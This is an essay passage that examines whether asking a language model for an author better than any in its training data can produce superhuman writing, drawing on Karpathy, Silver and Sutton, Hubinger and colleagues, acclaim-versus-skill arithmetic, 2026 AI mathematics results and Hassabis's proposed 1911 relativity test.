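Averaging is also a doubtful way to write better prose. The blog post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* treats the difference between the likeliest next word and the word an author chose as noise, which a good model can reduce. A commenter pointed out that one leading blogger tries to make each next sentence as surprising as possible. People read novels partly for their departures from the usual, whereas departures from the usual answer in an insurance quote are mostly mistakes.

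Interpolation is a kind of recombination because it combines what different people know. Cunningham proves that, in a simple model where separate effects add up, interpolation can answer questions no single person could. The points for crust and filling added up in this way in the two-part pie.

Priors are the assumptions a learner uses to fill gaps in its data. A network trained on astronomers' records might learn a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, because its priors fitted the real pattern better than the astronomers' did. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people this way.

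Tacit knowledge is the most relevant to writing. Karpathy (2023) observes in *State of GPT* that recognising a good haiku is much easier than writing one. A model can learn people's judgments from their ratings, then search for text they would rate highly. In an experiment that Cunningham cites, people preferred summaries from a model trained this way to human-written summaries 70% of the time. The human summarisers may have had different goals from the raters, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. And the gain came from scoring new outputs and training on the scores, which a user who only changes the prompt doesn't do.

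### Doubts about the request

Karpathy recommended in his talk asking for good work, because the training data contain both wrong student answers and expert ones, and a model imitates them all. His slides include prompts such as "Pretend you have IQ 120". But he warned against asking for an IQ of 400, which might be unlike anything in the data or, worse, resemble science fiction. He expected performance to improve and then decline as the requested IQ rose.

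IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 11 scores above 120, so the data must contain a great deal of their writing, whereas an IQ of 400 would be 20 standard deviations above average. Sutskever could accept Karpathy's warning and ask for someone only slightly better than the best authors. Karpathy gave no measurements of where the decline begins, so it's unclear whether this request would avoid it.

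In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because the data don't contain theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries that people have yet to make. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits. With data from 1,000 years ago it might have explained the event by God, and with data from 300 years ago, by Newton's mechanics. In their account, people moved beyond each of these explanations by testing ideas against the world. Asking such a model to write as a wiser author wouldn't have supplied the results of those tests, however the request was worded.

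They see a similar limit in human ratings. If an expert judges a cake from its recipe, a model can't discover a cake whose merits the expert fails to see, but it can if people eat the cake and report how it tasted. In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'*, Sutton has since criticised training on artificial data, saying "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds".

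However, some discoveries come from thinking harder about old evidence. One commenter on the blog post about superior text cited Charles Darwin, who saw an unusually deep orchid and correctly inferred that a moth with a very long tongue must exist. Human text may contain the evidence for many conclusions that no one has drawn. It also contains many readers' reactions, which give a model of prose a record of something like the tasting, though only for books that already exist.

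*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. The model's continuation of a prompt depends on what probably caused the prompt's words to appear. A user who types "by the greatest essayist who ever lived" wants the claim to be true, but the words show only that someone made it, and publishers and fans often make it about ordinary writers.

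If a prompt could guarantee quality, a good predictor would have to account for that quality, and the likeliest author might be an AI rather than a human genius. Suppose AI systems write a tenth of all pages, and one AI page in 1,000 reaches the requested level, compared with one human page in a million. The odds that an AI wrote a page of that quality are then 0.1 × 0.001 to 0.9 × 0.000001, or about 110 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues regard predictions of AI-written text as a serious safety problem, especially when the user doesn't realise what the model is predicting. They still consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and "slightly superhuman" abilities from such models.

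### What training leaves open

Sutskever's argument assumes that a model that predicts real people well will also predict an imaginary author better than any of them. But training checks a model's predictions only against existing text, and none of that text is by such an author. Hubinger and colleagues note that if all we know about a model is that it learned to predict its training data, its behaviour outside that data could be arbitrary.

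Imagine three models that have learned from a large fair where pies scored from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.

| Mark requested | First model's pies | Second model's pies | Third model's pies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | As requested | As requested | As requested |
| 10 | Score 10 | Score 9 | Score 5 |

The first model continues the trend, the second treats any high number as a request for the best in the training data, and the third ignores unfamiliar numbers. All three fit the training data equally well, and we couldn't distinguish them by adding more pies with marks from 1 to 9. Whether a real model behaves like the first depends on how its design and training lead it to generalise.

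Taken strictly, this argument would imply that models respond arbitrarily to almost every long prompt, because almost every long prompt is new. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of a rap battle between two fictional worlds, which probably appears nowhere in the training data. Models handle such prompts well, so their behaviour on new input is clearly not arbitrary. But the rap battle combines familiar things in a new way, whereas the request for a 10 goes beyond the range of the labels.

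Requests beyond the range of the data sometimes work. GPT-4 found a line far outside its examples, but it moved in small steps and received a score after each one. Chess models pushed too far towards skill produced illegal moves. A single request for an author better than any in the data is a step of unknown size, and the model receives no score afterwards.

A model asked to write like an author better than any in its data may fail because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Cunningham illustrates the second possibility with two prompts to a hypothetical model that has learned from old records to predict the movements of Venus better than any astronomer. The question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" should get an astronomer's answer, including the astronomer's error. The opening "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" should get the correct position,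 because the model is predicting the record instead of a person's opinion.

The best prompt may be one that doesn't mention an author. Asking for the greatest astronomer in history might still reproduce an error that every great astronomer in the data made. A prompt without an author is harder to think of for essays and novels, because no record of the world contains the text of a novel better than any in the data.

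Repeated sampling can help distinguish missing abilities from unused ones. If a model writes a brilliant page once in 10,000 attempts, it has the ability, but a user needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of seeing such a page. A prompt that raised the rate to one in 100 would cut this to about 69 attempts. If the model can't write the page at all, asking for a better author won't help, though new facts or worked examples in the prompt might.

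### When the label is reputation

Text usually comes with signs of acclaim, such as prizes, sales and praise, rather than a measure of its author's skill. Acclaim depends partly on luck, so conditioning on it selects for luck as well as skill, just as conditioning on good outcomes selects for gambles that happened to pay off.

Let an author's acclaim be the sum of skill and luck. Assume that skill and luck are independent, follow bell curves with an average of 0, and have the same standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any acclaim is then due to skill:

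expected skill = acclaim / 2

An author with an acclaim of 4 has an expected skill of 2. If the same relation holds at an acclaim of 6, asking for that acclaim implies a skill of 3.

Even then, asking for more acclaim than any author in the data has received may not produce more skill than any of them has. Among 10,000 authors, the highest acclaim will typically be about 5.4, so a request for 6 is slightly beyond the data. That request implies a skill of 3, but the most skilled of those authors will typically have a skill of about 3.9. To reach 3.9, a user would have to ask for an acclaim of 7.8, which about one author in 60 million would have.

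Greater acclaim can also stop indicating greater skill. Suppose one author in 1,000 becomes a celebrity for reasons unrelated to skill, which adds 5 to their acclaim.

| Acclaim requested | Share of such authors who are celebrities | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.8 |

Celebrities are too rare to matter much at an acclaim of 4, but they are the majority at 6, because fame is a more likely explanation for such high acclaim than an extreme combination of skill and ordinary luck. A model that had learned this relation correctly would write worse when the user asked for more acclaim. If the data contained few authors above 4, a model might instead miss the change and continue the earlier trend, which would give the user better writing.

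### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

In 2026 AI systems proved many results that no person had proved, so their output went beyond human text. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had taken 88 hours to produce a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI", the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and the Xena Project reported that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs. These accounts describe the search and the checking in more detail than the training. Silver and Sutton report that in training, an earlier system, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more while a proof checker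 judged its attempts. Mathematical systems may therefore have succeeded through practice with feedback, large numbers of attempts or more persistent use of human techniques. None of these reports compares the same model with and without a request to surpass every mathematician, so the discoveries don't show what effect such a request has.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would control what a model could have copied. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, the idea is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

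The date is well chosen. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein had also noticed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, but the prediction he published that year of how far the Sun bends starlight was about half the correct value. A model that imitated the best physicist in its data would repeat the error, while one that derived general relativity would correct it and explain Mercury's orbit.

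Yudkowsky had suggested a broader version in a comment on the blog post about superior text. A developer would train a model on scientific papers up to 2010, each preceded by its date and title, then give it dates and titles from 2020. Another commenter objected that a paper on a newly found species of bacteria reports facts that cannot be inferred from earlier papers. The model might also write what someone in 2010 would have imagined a 2020 paper to be. Hubinger and colleagues also consider it unclear whether a model trained on past text can generalise to later dates. General relativity avoids part of this problem, since Einstein worked it out largely from evidence already available.

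If a model passed the test, it would have beaten every source in its training data on an important problem. To find out whether asking for a better author helped, researchers would have to give the same model the same number of attempts under different prompts. They could ask for an ordinary physicist of 1911 in one prompt, ask for a physicist better than any who had lived in another, and present only the evidence in a third. They would also have to keep later editions and misdated scans out of the training data and avoid giving hints in their questions.

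People have begun to train models on old text. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes one, Mr. Chatterbox, trained on out-of-copyright books in the British Library. The model is weak, so its failure would be poor evidence about whether a prompt could make a strong model surpass its sources. A fair test needs a model that can at least follow the physics of 1911, but far less text survives from before that year than today's leading models are trained on.
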